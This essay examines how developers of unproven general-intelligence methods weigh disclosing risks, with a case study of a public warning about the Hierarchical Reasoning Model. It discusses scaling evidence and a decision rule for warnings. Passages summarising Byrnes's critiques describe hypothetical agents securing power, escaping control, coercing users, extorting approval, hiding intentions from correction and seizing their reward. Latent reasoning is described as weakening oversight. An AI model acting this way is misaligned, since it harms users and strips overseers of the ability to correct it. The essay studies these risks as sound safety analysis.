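# Disclosing the Risks of Research Toward General Intelligence Before It Is Proven

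## What general-intelligence projects are and what their developers can disclose

A general-intelligence project is research whose stated aim is to build AI that can learn and do most intellectual tasks that people can, or to develop a method that contributes to such AI. Researchers usually call the goal artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Universities, companies and lone programmers have pursued it for decades, mostly without being able to show in advance that their approach would work. Some scholars think AGI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Developers therefore have to decide what to tell others about dangers that would arise only if the research succeeds.

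A hypothetical team of five researchers has a new learning method, and their small model beats much larger ones on a few kinds of puzzle. Nobody has tried the method on language or at a hundred times the size. The researchers suspect that they have found a missing part of general intelligence, though they are far from sure. Their paper could say nothing about risk, or it could include a sentence on misuse that would fit any paper. It could also say what the researchers tell each other in private, that if the method scales, many more groups could build very capable systems, and sooner. Some readers would be grateful for that statement, and others would take it for advertising.

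### Why weak results can matter

Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) point out in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* that an AI can be general without being very sophisticated. Transformative capability is more demanding, since it requires AI able to change the economy, science or the balance of power on the scale of the industrial revolution. Superintelligence, the declared goal of some newer companies, means AI that far exceeds human intelligence.

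A project is safety-relevant if it has a real chance of changing how soon dangerous AI arrives, how dangerous it is, or how well people can oversee it. A method might make dangerous AI arrive sooner by reducing training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, which many laws use as a threshold. It might also speed up arrival by aiding recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that builds more capable AI systems. A method can also weaken oversight without making the model smarter. For example, latent reasoning takes place in a model's internal numbers instead of in readable text, so overseers lose a source of evidence.

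None of this requires impressive results today. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method has a 1 percent chance of bringing dangerous AI forward by five years and otherwise changes nothing. The average acceleration is only about 18 days, but if the unlikely outcome happens, governments and safety researchers lose five years of preparation.

*Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) describes a "composition problem", in which two innocent-looking pieces of research together enable serious misuse, and a "slow drip problem", in which a field advances so gradually that nobody can say which paper made it dangerous. Both suggest that a single result's weakness is poor evidence that it is harmless. But if any paper might contribute to something dangerous, then every paper is safety-relevant and the term is useless as a warning. The definition avoids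 this only by requiring "a real chance", which somebody has to support with evidence about the particular method.

Hype means claims about a project's benefits or dangers that are stronger than its evidence supports. It is separate from whether the project's method is relevant to safety, since a team can hype an unimportant method or accurately describe the puzzle scores of a safety-relevant one. A false alarm, which is a warning about a method that turns out not to matter, need not involve hype. If the five researchers say there is a 1 percent chance of trouble and no trouble comes, they raised a false alarm without exaggerating.

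### Disclosing a result and disclosing a risk

Result disclosure means publishing a method and its results. Risk disclosure means stating what harm a method or line of research could contribute to, how likely that harm is, and what the evidence is. A team can disclose both, only its results, only the risks, or neither.

A team can publish both its result and a warning about the risks, so that readers can check the warning against the method. It can also publish only the result, which has long been the habit in machine learning. Partnership on AI, an organization that brings companies and other groups together on AI policy, observes that discussing the harms of one's own work is less common in machine learning than in biomedicine. If the team publishes a warning without the method, outsiders learn that there may be a danger but have little means of judging whether the warning is sound. The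 team can also publish neither. Fitzgerald and colleagues found six AGI projects that were already active in 2017 but had no public presence at the time, perhaps because they were in "stealth mode" or had not yet made a website.

Debates about publication often conflate these choices. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version, citing "concerns about malicious applications". *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) describes the disagreement that followed. Some researchers supported the decision, while others, including Zachary Lipton, attacked it. Lipton suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a disingenuous media strategy to create hype. These two complaints need different evidence, because the first depends on how fast other groups could build the same model and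 the second on what grounds OpenAI had for its warning. One could consistently hold that OpenAI should have released the full model with the same warning.

Whittlestone and Ovadya trace such disagreements to a few underlying beliefs. People differ over whether misuse is a greater risk than the concentration of power in a few wealthy groups that keep their research to themselves, and over whether withholding research works when someone else may publish it anyway. They also differ over how soon much more capable systems will arrive, and hence whether the field needs new habits now. This last belief matters most for an unproven method, because the method does little harm in its present form. Concern about concentrated power hardly applies to a team that publishes its method in full and adds a paragraph on risk, since that paragraph doesn't restrict anyone's access to the research.

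### Content, timing, recipients and publicity

Whittlestone and Ovadya also divided the decision to release research into content (what to release), timing (when) and distribution (where and to whom). Their scheme is still a useful way to see how many options a team has. Ovadya and Whittlestone's companion paper lists the options in full and adds that public access itself comes in "varying degrees of publicity". Publicity should be treated as a separate choice because a warning depends on it so heavily.

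The content developers can disclose ranges from a system that anyone can run, through source code, training data and trained models, to a paper that explains the concept in more or less detail. The last item on the list is "harmful use case ideas", which can also be described in more or less detail. A statement of risk is therefore a kind of content, and developers can choose how specific to make it. The five researchers could write that their method may lower the cost of capable systems without listing the modifications they would try next.

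A team can publish at once, announce a publication date in advance, review whether to publish at intervals, say every two months, or wait for an outside event such as another group's replication. It can also stage the release, publishing a result or model in steps with time between them to watch for harm. A team can release the warning and the code at different times. For example, it might publish its method now and promise a fuller account of the risks once it has run a larger experiment.

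A team can disclose to the whole public, to applicants it approves one by one, to people who have passed some kind of audit, or to an informal circle of trusted groups. Partnership on AI also raises the possibility that publishers could require researchers to submit a discussion of risks before accepting a paper, but share that discussion only with reviewers.

Researchers often decide how much to publicize their work without calling it a decision. Whittlestone and Ovadya note that researchers do not run a media campaign for every publication. The same warning can appear in a paper's limitations section, where a few dozen specialists will read it, or at the start of a newspaper interview.

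Ovadya and Whittlestone were concerned with fake audio, video, images and text, and their account of harm starts with a malicious user. They consider whether that person knows of the capability, can use it and finds it worthwhile. A method for general intelligence might also cause harm without a malicious user, through an accident or a system that its makers fail to control. Their menu of options still applies in that case, but their account of harm applies only in part.

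### When true information is the hazard

A truthful warning can add to the danger it describes. The usual term for this kind of risk, "information hazard", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, "(true) information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The information may be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or just an idea. Bostrom notes that merely showing something is possible sometimes makes it likelier that someone else will succeed in repeating it.

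An attention hazard arises when drawing attention to potent ideas or data increases risk, even though they are already "known". Bostrom argues that an adversary has to search through countless ways to do harm to find the effective ones, and that a defender who publicly discusses the worst vulnerabilities shortens the search.

The five researchers create an idea hazard when they report their result, because every competent laboratory then knows that a small model of a certain design can solve hard puzzles. A warning adds an attention hazard by singling out their paper, among this year's thousands, as one they think could lead to general intelligence. Readers could act on the warning out of ambition, without any malice.

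Bostrom's paper catalogs such hazards without estimating how common or serious they are, so it gives a team reason to think before warning but not to conclude that silence is better. Clumsy concealment can also backfire, since an adversary who notices it may infer that the secret is valuable. The definition covers only true information, so it excludes the damage an exaggerated warning can do through hype.

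### Who the developers are

Seth Baum, a researcher at the think tank Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, made the first attempt to list every active AGI project and describe its relevance to ethics and risk. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45 projects. According to the institute's summary, they were spread over 30 countries and most were not active on safety, with academic projects "especially absent".

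Three years later, Fitzgerald and colleagues counted 72 projects in 37 countries. Most of the increase came from better searching, since 24 of the 39 newly listed projects had already existed in 2017. Twelve of Baum's original 45 had gone inactive. Most projects were small or medium-sized, and the largest had over 100 times the full-time staff of the smallest. OpenAI and DeepMind were among the largest in both surveys and went on to lead the industry. A project's stated aim therefore does not distinguish the few that become highly influential from the many that fade. Fitzgerald and colleagues also found many projects that claimed to focus on AGI but showed no other sign of working on it, and they counted these separately.

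Fitzgerald and colleagues sorted the 72 projects by what each said or did about AGI safety. Eighteen had dedicated safety efforts, twelve acknowledged the issue without working on it, and four dismissed it. There was too little public information to classify the other 38, more than half of the total. Over the same period, 33 projects had put at least some of their AGI code online. Fitzgerald and colleagues read the safety figures as strong evidence of widespread neglect, but granted that some teams may attend to safety without saying so. That reservation matters less for disclosure, where the question is whether projects discuss safety publicly.

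The contrast between universities and companies is weaker than the summaries suggest. Among purely academic projects, 5 of 13 (38 percent) were active on safety or at least acknowledged it, compared with 19 of 42 (45 percent) purely corporate ones. With so few projects, that gap is weak evidence of a real difference. If academics really are more reticent, one possible reason is what Bostrom's paper calls a signaling hazard, in which serious researchers may avoid a topic that attracts crackpots for fear of looking like crackpots themselves.

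### What newer companies say about risk

Ben Goertzel led OpenCog, an open-source project included in both surveys, and is now setting up OpenBGI. It is to combine a foundation with a commercial arm and build AGI on an architecture in which language models are only one component. *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* says that human-level AGI could emerge in 12 to 18 months, or could easily take 36 to 48. Goertzel is "not extremely concerned" about predictions of inevitable doom. He concedes that developing AGI in the open carries risks, but holds that a race between secretive companies carries much greater ones. This comparison is more than most developers offer, but he names no particular harm from open development and does not show the analysis behind his ranking.

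Several better-funded companies are also betting on approaches other than today's large language models. Ineffable Intelligence, which David Silver founded in London after leaving Google DeepMind, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion (Fortune, 2026). Silver considers language models limited because they are built on human knowledge, and he wants to build a superintelligence that learns by trial and error, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. He told Wired that developing agents inside simulations will help with safety, because researchers can watch how an agent treats others, including lesser intelligences (*The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, 2026). In proposing this way to detect bad behavior, Silver does not say what harm he fears or how likely it is, and the method helps only to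 the extent that agents behave the same way outside the simulation.

AMI Labs, the Paris company of AI pioneer Yann LeCun, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding*, 2026). It develops world models, which learn to predict how physical situations unfold and what actions will lead to. In a talk that Brown University (2026) covered, LeCun dismissed the expectation that language models will reach human-level intelligence as "complete BS". On its home page, AMI Labs promises "controllable and safe" AI, open publications and open-source code, but mentions no danger from its own work. In an article on the site of the Singapore Economic Development Board, LeCun claims only that the approach will be "safer and, in a way, more controllable" than language models. Even if LeCun is right, a system safer than its rivals can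 still be dangerous, and readers do not learn how large the remaining risk is.

Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". The statement implies that superintelligence would be unsafe without such care, but outsiders can't tell from it whether safety is in fact ahead.

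Sapient Intelligence, the smallest of these companies, has come closest to admitting danger outright. It developed the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a puzzle-solving network with only 27 million parameters, and its founders are confident of reaching AGI first. In *Two Gen Zers turned down millions from Elon Musk* (Roytburg, 2025), one founder, William Chen, said that he and his co-founder liken smarter-than-human AI to Pandora's box. "If we're not going to make it, someone else will," he said. The comparison implies that such AI would bring something bad, but Chen did not say what. He hoped that Sapient would be the one to build it.

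## How to judge whether an unproven method matters for safety

Founders' statements about danger, such as Chen's comparison to Pandora's box, depend on their temperament and investors as well as on the technology. Judging the method itself requires estimating how likely it is to work beyond its first experiments and what a working version would do. Researchers can gather some evidence on both before the method is proven, but most of it is weak, and some common tests mislead in predictable ways.

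### Four routes to safety relevance

A new method can give more capability for the same training compute. Researchers express this gain as a multiplier, so a method that needs a tenth of the compute to match the old one is a tenfold gain. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, Anson Ho guesses that better algorithms and data together cut the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with a plausible range of twofold to fiftyfold. A single method with a tenfold gain would then equal about a year of ordinary progress, or more than three years if the yearly rate is only twofold.

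A method can also remove a known limit. Most language models stop learning when their training ends. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes agents that would keep learning for years from the results of their own actions. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error to earn a numerical reward), has since cofounded Oak Lab to build such agents, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Comparisons of compute can miss this kind of change, because no amount of compute would give the old method the new ability. Safety tests before release would also be less useful, because the system could learn something dangerous afterwards. Steven Byrnes, who works on how to give future AI acceptable goals, expects in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that open-ended learning will bring "another set of severe alignment challenges".

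A method can also matter for safety because it makes a system harder to oversee, and latent reasoning is one example. Silver and Sutton think it "highly unlikely" that human language is the best medium for machine reasoning, and they expect more efficient ones to exist. They accept that moving away from human ways of thinking may make AI harder to interpret. How much overseers would lose depends on how faithfully the readable reasoning had reflected what the model was doing. Continual learning also makes oversight harder. Byrnes points out in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that researchers trying to understand the internals of a system that keeps learning would have to pause it repeatedly to analyze it again, while a less careful competitor would not.

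Finally, a method can make strong models cheap enough for many more people to train or run, even if it adds nothing to what the best models can do. Distillation, for example, trains a small model to imitate a large one. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms make models of a given ability about three times cheaper to run each year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. These figures measure different things. Byrnes warns in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that estimates of training efficiency and running costs can show similar numbers for quite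 different reasons.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, conclude that the largest efficiency gains of the past decade appear mainly at large compute budgets, which favors rich laboratories. A team that thinks its method matters for safety should therefore say at what scale it expects the method to help. A method that helps mainly at enormous scale could speed up a race among a few companies, while one that helps on a single graphics card could give thousands of people access to capable models, making misuse the more obvious worry.

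### What early tests can show

The five researchers' small model beat much larger ones on puzzles, but the comparison did not hold training compute equal. A small network can use a lot of compute if it goes over its data many times, and the larger models had to learn far more than puzzles. A fair test would use the same compute, data and tuning effort for the new method and a good conventional one.

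Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, shows why comparisons between methods must use the same data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took one published recipe for building and training a language model and one public collection of text. They trained models on the different combinations of recipe and text with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, newer data improved compute efficiency 12-fold, while newer recipes improved it only 3.7-fold. A team that introduces a new architecture along with cleaner data could easily credit the architecture with an improvement that came from the data.

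A method can also look better than it is because it was tuned more carefully than the method it was compared with. Researchers long believed that SGD, a simple training algorithm, was much worse than the alternative, Adam, for transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that found only a very small gap once SGD had the right settings. Inventors usually know how to tune their own method and have little reason to spend weeks tuning the alternatives.

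An ablation removes one component at a time to find out which produces the gain. This matters for a warning because a team may be alarmed about the wrong part of its system, as outsiders' ablations of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model later suggested. But ablations can mislead because components interact. When Gundlach and colleagues measured several improvements separately, the gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, whereas the same improvements together gave only 7.9-fold. Two components may correct the same weakness, so that either is useful alone and the second adds little. Removing one from a finished system may then make that component look unimportant.

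Ablations at one size also say nothing about larger sizes. To see what is at stake, suppose that the old method's error, above some unavoidable minimum, falls with training compute C as A × C^(−α), and the new method's as B × C^(−β). The new method's compute advantage, at the performance the old one reaches with compute C, is then

(A/B)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β).

The advantage is the same at every scale if α and β are equal, and it grows with scale if β is larger. With invented but plausible values of α = 0.07 and β = 0.10, the advantage grows as C^0.3, so it doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. A method that only matches the old one at 10¹⁶ FLOP would be about 60 times as efficient at 10²² FLOP. It could even start out worse than the old method and overtake it later. But if α is actually 0.08, the 60-fold advantage shrinks to about 16-fold, so a small error in measuring the slope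 causes a large error in the forecast.

The efficiency advantage of transformers seems to have grown with scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared them with LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one step at a time. Transformers were 7.9 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. The researchers extrapolated an advantage of about 77 times at the compute budgets of 2017. Ho objects that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimates for recent models extrapolate the trend by five or more orders of magnitude, and the slope might change over that range. His objection casts doubt on the exact multipliers at large scale, but not on the finding that the gap widened within the range tested.

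Testing at several scales is therefore the most informative thing the five researchers could do, but also the least affordable. Even a flat result would not show what happens at scales they can't afford to test. Only the big laboratories could settle the matter, and they are also best placed to exploit a positive answer.

Replication by outsiders guards against other errors, such as test answers that leaked into the training data, lucky settings or mistakes in the code. Even leading laboratories need it. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published influential advice on how to divide compute between a larger model and more training text. Two years later a DeepMind team, working on a model called Chinchilla, found instead that developers should increase both equally. According to Gundlach and colleagues, researchers traced the earlier error partly to the small size of the models tested and to parameters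 left out of the count. A successful replication would show that the five researchers' puzzle scores are real, but not whether the method works on language.

### How often new methods turn out to matter

*Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, was mainly about machine translation. It reported record translation scores with less training compute than earlier systems, along with an experiment on parsing English sentences. A careful reader could have inferred that the design was efficient and might work on other tasks, but little in the paper pointed to systems that write software or prove theorems.

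Since then researchers have proposed many alternatives to the transformer, but none has replaced it. Skarupke (2026), in *How LLMs Keep on Getting Better*, observes that open language models still look very similar to the 2017 design, and that alternatives such as Mamba 2 and linear attention "aren't really used yet". This is slightly overstated, since some open models from Alibaba and Nvidia combine such components with ordinary attention. Still, these methods once looked like successors, and after years of work they have been only partly adopted.

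The successes were rare but enormous. Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a 3,360-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The move from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, a better division of compute between model size and training text contributed 3.7, and everything else they included contributed about 2.6. Because these factors multiply, they are best compared by their logarithms. By that measure, the move to transformers accounts for 72 percent of the gain, the better division of compute for 16 percent, and everything else for 12 percent. An earlier estimate put the whole gain at 22,000-fold. Better data may explain part of the difference, since Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, which Patel and Han found to be important.

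Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025 and found that training compute explained 80 to 90 percent of the performance differences at the frontier. Away from the frontier, better techniques substantially reduced the compute that developers needed. The study shows that recent refinements mattered less than scale at the frontier, but nearly all models of those years were transformers, so we can't infer from it what a successor to the transformer would do. It therefore does little to weaken the case for worrying about new methods.

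Expert intuition is not much help in picking the exceptions. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) compared a specially trained system with 25 human experts at predicting which of two research ideas would score higher on a set of benchmarks. On ideas about language processing, the system was right 64.4 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent, and it beat the experts by a large margin. Choosing the better of two ideas is also much easier than recognizing one that will change the field.

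For an architecture with good results on a few puzzles, a probability of 1 or 2 percent is a judgment rather than a measured frequency, because there have been one overwhelming success and several partial ones, with no agreed count of the attempts.

### Analyzing a design before it works

Experiments help estimate whether a method will work. What it would do if it worked depends partly on its design, which people can study before anyone builds it.

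LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes a system that would learn a world model and plan with it. One component, the Intrinsic Cost module, would calculate a single number for the system's "discomfort", and the system would act to keep that number low over the long run. Low battery or physical damage might raise the number, while new experiences, human company and the sight of happy people might lower it. LeCun wanted the module to be unchangeable so that the system could not drift toward bad behavior.

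*LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023) argues from this description that the system might escape human control. A capable planner that dislikes a low battery, and realizes that people may decline to recharge it, has a reason to secure its own power supply. One that craves novelty has a reason to stop people from confining it to dull work. Byrnes argues that engineers could not simply remove these drives, because curiosity may be essential for learning and because even an ordinary goal, such as designing a better solar cell, is easier to achieve with more resources and no interference.

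The social drives might restrain such a system, but LeCun described them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how they would work. In his version, people label videos for joy, praise and pain, and engineers train a network on the labels and freeze it inside the module. A planner that searches widely for high-scoring outcomes will tend to find the network's mistakes. The system could score very well by keeping people drugged and grateful, or by finding strange images that fool the network.

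A commenter objected that LeCun's module would receive the world model's internal representations rather than raw video. Byrnes conceded that this might ease one of the problems, but said people would then have to label representations they cannot read. Another response, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), proposed changes to the architecture. So critics and defenders could argue productively about particular components of a system that did not exist.

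LeCun argues that intelligence does not by itself create a desire to dominate, and that engineers can make AI safe step by step, as they did with aircraft. The first point does not answer Byrnes, whose argument requires only that an AI have a goal and be able to plan. The second is a stronger reply, but it depends on whether people can see and survive the early failures, which was also at issue in Byrnes's dispute with Silver and Sutton.

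Silver and Sutton discuss danger more openly than many researchers who propose new methods. They accept that agents pursuing long-term goals on their own would give people fewer chances to intervene. They also expect safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could notice that it is causing distress and change course. Real-world experiments take time, which may slow AI self-improvement. People could also gradually correct a flawed reward. In their example, a user asks to become fitter, a neural network turns heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward, and the user's feedback then adjusts that network. They grant that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

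In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) replied that an agent rewarded for the user's step count could force the user to exercise, or attach the step tracker to a paint shaker. An agent rewarded for approval could extort that approval from the user. Using feedback to choose among reward functions doesn't help if every available function has such a loophole. Today developers notice the bad behavior, switch the agent off and change the reward. Byrnes expects this to stop working once an agent can foresee the correction and hide its intentions. Years of impressive and profitable demonstrations would then be poor evidence of safety.

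One commenter thought that the same loopholes would hold back capabilities. An AI that does research and is rewarded for papers that merely look good would produce worthless ones, so its developers would have to fix the problem before it could become powerful. Byrnes answered that a person could withhold the reward until a project had clearly succeeded, for example until the money was in the bank. This could produce a very capable agent with no concern for people, and the method would work until the agent could seize control of the reward. The main question is whether commercial pressure forces developers to solve the safety problem or only to postpone it.

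Sutton has questioned whether people can judge the safety of unproven methods, saying of the AIs they fear, "They don't even exist yet". Byrnes counters that Sutton's own paper draws conclusions about future AI by reasoning about algorithms. Sutton replied to the critique on X, but their disagreement goes beyond reward functions. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports Sutton's view that strict control over AI's goals may be unnecessary and inadvisable, and someone who holds that view will not count every loss of control as a harm.

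Byrnes overstates his case when he says one could be "all-but-certain" that a powerful agent of this kind was only pretending to be nice. He had to fill gaps in both proposals, and he thinks a safe reward function probably exists. His case is stronger as a criticism of the published proposals, which give no good reason to trust the finished system. His argument doesn't show that either design will work, but the five researchers could still do the same kind of analysis now by asking what their system would try to achieve if it became a thousand times more capable, and how anyone would notice a problem.

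### A rule for deciding whether to warn

Suppose the team will publish its result in any case and has only to decide whether to add a public warning. Let p be the chance that the method matters. Let b be the harm that the warning prevents if it does, for example by giving others time to prepare, and a the harm that the warning adds by speeding others up. Finally, let c be the cost that the team and its readers pay whether or not the method matters, such as time and lost credibility. A warning is worth making when

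p(b − a) > c.

If p = 0.02, b = 100 and c = 1, in arbitrary units of harm, the decision depends on a. When a = 30, p(b − a) is 0.02 × 70 = 1.4, which exceeds c, so the team should warn. When a = 60, it is 0.02 × 40 = 0.8, so the team should not. The decision changes at a = 50. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured a or b for a real warning.

A low p, the probability that a method will work, doesn't settle whether to warn about it, though people often treat it as decisive. It reduces the expected benefit of a warning and the expected acceleration in the same proportion, since a warning about a method that will probably never work will probably neither prevent harm nor speed up anything that matters. Byrnes complains in his introduction to brain-like AGI that some people talk as if nobody should act against a possible catastrophe until they are more than 99.9 percent sure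 of it. The rule requires far less certainty than that.

A low p therefore doesn't determine whether b − a is positive or negative. It matters only in comparison with the fixed cost. With a = 30, halving p to 0.01 reduces the net benefit to 0.7, and the warning is no longer worth its cost. If the warning is a single sentence in a paper, its cost is close to zero, so p hardly matters and the team should ask whether b exceeds a. If a is greater than b, a higher p strengthens the case for silence. With a = 120, the expected loss is 0.4 at p = 0.02 and 10 at p = 0.5.

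The rule is least useful when p is unknown, as it usually is. With a = 30, the team should warn if p is above about 1.4 percent, but no early test can distinguish 1 percent from 2. The decision then depends on how likely the team considers each possible value of p, a judgment it can barely justify. Suppose the team thinks p is either 0.1 percent or 5 percent. If it considers the two equally likely, the average is 2.55 percent and it should warn. If it considers the low figure four times as likely as the high one, the average is 1.08 percent and it should not.

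Correlated errors are harder to notice. Enthusiasm for a method can inflate both the estimate of its chances and the estimate of how much a warning would achieve. If the true values are p = 0.01 and b = 50, with a still at 30, the net benefit is 0.2, so two twofold overestimates have produced a figure, 1.4, that is seven times too high. Outside confirmation may not reveal this, because several groups that reuse the team's code and data can repeat the same mistake.

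Teams across a field can also make the same error. If a hundred teams each put p at 2 percent and all of them warn, about two of the warnings will concern methods that matter and 98 will be false alarms, provided the estimates are correct. If all the teams relied on the same kind of misleading small-scale test, perhaps none of the methods will matter. Each false alarm may make readers less willing to listen to the next team, and a team can easily leave out this effect when it estimates its own c.

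## A public warning about one architecture and how it turned out

In mid-2025 an outside observer warned publicly that research like the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a new puzzle-solving network from Sapient Intelligence, might soon lead to general intelligence. The observer gave a probability and a date. That date has passed, other researchers have analyzed the design, and Sapient has built a language model on it, so we can compare the warning with what happened.

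### The design and the claims of June 2025

Most language models work through a hard problem by writing out intermediate steps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, call this "a crutch" and propose latent reasoning instead. HRM consists of two small transformers that take turns. A fast module does the detailed work and a slow module sets the overall direction. Each has a state, a set of internal numbers that changes at every step. If x is the puzzle, z_L the fast module's state and z_H the slow module's, one cycle is

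z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x), repeated T times, and then

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L), once.

Networks that apply the same step repeatedly tend to settle early, after which further steps change almost nothing. In HRM, the fast module settles on a partial result while the slow module's state stays fixed. The slow module then updates, which gives the fast module a new context and restarts its computation.

After a few cycles, the network produces an answer from the slow state. An outer loop then either stops or repeats the whole procedure from the state the network has reached. During training, the developers score the answer and adjust the weights after every pass, so the network learns to improve on its previous answers.

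Wang and colleagues tested HRM on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new grid. HRM, with 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training examples, solved about 41 percent of the tasks (the paper's text gives 40.3). Two vastly larger models, OpenAI's o3-mini-high and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, scored 34.5 and 21.2 percent. Wang and colleagues also reported nearly perfect results on hard Sudoku puzzles and large mazes, where the language models solved none. They described HRM as a potential "transformative advancement toward universal computation and general-purpose reasoning systems". Fortune reported that the founders believe it can surpass transformers entirely.

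### The warning and its forecast

*I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, argued that the safety community had concentrated too heavily on large language models. Developers train these models on random samples of text and then stop, whereas people learn continuously, one experience after another, with a brain that needs about as much power as a lightbulb. The author, who drew on Steven Byrnes's essays about brain-like AI, thought several research efforts were close to giving machines the same ability. The post named HRM as the most promising. Another was test-time training, in which part of a model keeps adjusting its weights as new data come in.

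HRM fits this description badly. Its developers trained it on batches of examples, as they would any other network, and its weights stay fixed while it solves a puzzle. Like the other methods, it does spend more computation on each example. But the most worrying part of the author's argument, a system that never stops learning, did not follow from HRM's results.

The author gave a probability of about 75 percent that a new model meeting four conditions would appear before 1 February 2026. It would not be adapted or distilled from a larger pretrained model. It would come from or be inspired by this line of research, match or beat GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading model of 2023) in language, and have at most a tenth as many parameters. The author also expected it to keep learning in use and to have effectively no limit on the context it could handle. In the simplest case, Sapient would adapt HRM to language,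 scale it up and find that "it just works".

The post asked safety researchers to move some resources from language models to these architectures, and to work out what "aligned" could mean for a system whose weights keep changing. It suggested training a continually learning model by interacting with it, the way people raise children. It also called for someone to ask the companies involved about their safety plans.

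Commenters put the odds much lower. One gave 10 percent, and another put the chance that any new architecture would surpass transformers within two years at close to 1 percent. A market on the forecasting site Manifold stood at 12 percent and later at 9, although it was about a model based on HRM, which was narrower than the author's forecast. One commenter pointed out that even 12 percent was a lot if the outcome could raise the risk of human extinction, a point that the decision rule for warnings supports.

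The main dispute was over what the puzzle scores implied. The author estimated that HRM used thousands of times fewer parameters than o3-mini, and argued that even if most of this advantage disappeared at larger scale, the rest would amount to a new paradigm. A commenter replied that AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for board games, probably had about 23 million parameters and was excellent at Go. This comparison made HRM's size much less surprising, since a small network that masters one kind of task is not unusual. Another commenter reasoned that if HRM had worked on language without much trouble, its developers would have published that result. This argument was weaker, because a team may publish early for many reasons.

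A commenter also pointed out a weakness in the forecast. GPT-4 was rumored to have 1.8 trillion parameters, so a model with 180 billion would have counted as ten times smaller, and ordinary open models with about 70 billion were already roughly as good as the original GPT-4. Whether the forecast came true therefore depended almost entirely on whether a model counted as "inspired by" the research. The commenter suggested setting the threshold in training compute or data instead, which would have made a success more impressive and a failure easier to recognize.

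### Whether to post it at all

One reader objected to the post being published at all. The reader wrote that anyone who expects an architecture to be much more efficient than current language models "should not talk about it", because people who build AI also read the forum. The reader did not mind a general reminder that other architectures might scale well, but argued that an author with exceptionally good intuitions about which ones would scale was using up "maybe the single most valuable common resource that we have: the timeline".

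The author replied that the post contained no secret knowledge. Test-time training had been the subject of one of the two pinned posts on a popular Reddit forum, another of the projects had reached the front page of Hacker News, and HRM was widely discussed on X. Commenters kept recommending links that were already in the post. The author said the aim was to point out a trend rather than any individual design.

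The facts support much of this reply. According to ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, discussions of HRM on X drew over 4 million views, and YouTube videos about it drew more than 475,000. One more forum post could have added little attention. But an attention hazard is still possible, because the post named HRM as the best candidate on its list.

The forecast was also hard to reconcile with the author's modesty. If the author had no special insight, readers had little reason to prefer 75 percent to the market's 9 or 12, and the post was useful mainly for its questions about continual learning. But if the author did, the reader's objection applied in full. Asked why HRM should scale when most things don't, the author cited the efficiency figures and the human brain, and said a complete answer would be too long for a comment. So the post publicized a confident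 number without most of the reasoning safety researchers would have needed to check it.

### What outside tests found

In August 2025 ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, tested HRM on puzzles it keeps off the internet. HRM solved 32 percent of 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks. The drop from 41 percent was larger than usual, but ARC Prize would have expected a score of about 10 percent or less if the model had merely fitted the public puzzles. On the harder ARC-AGI-2 it solved 2 percent, which ARC Prize did not consider meaningful progress. The original result was therefore real, and impressive for the model's size, but did not extend to harder puzzles of the same kind.

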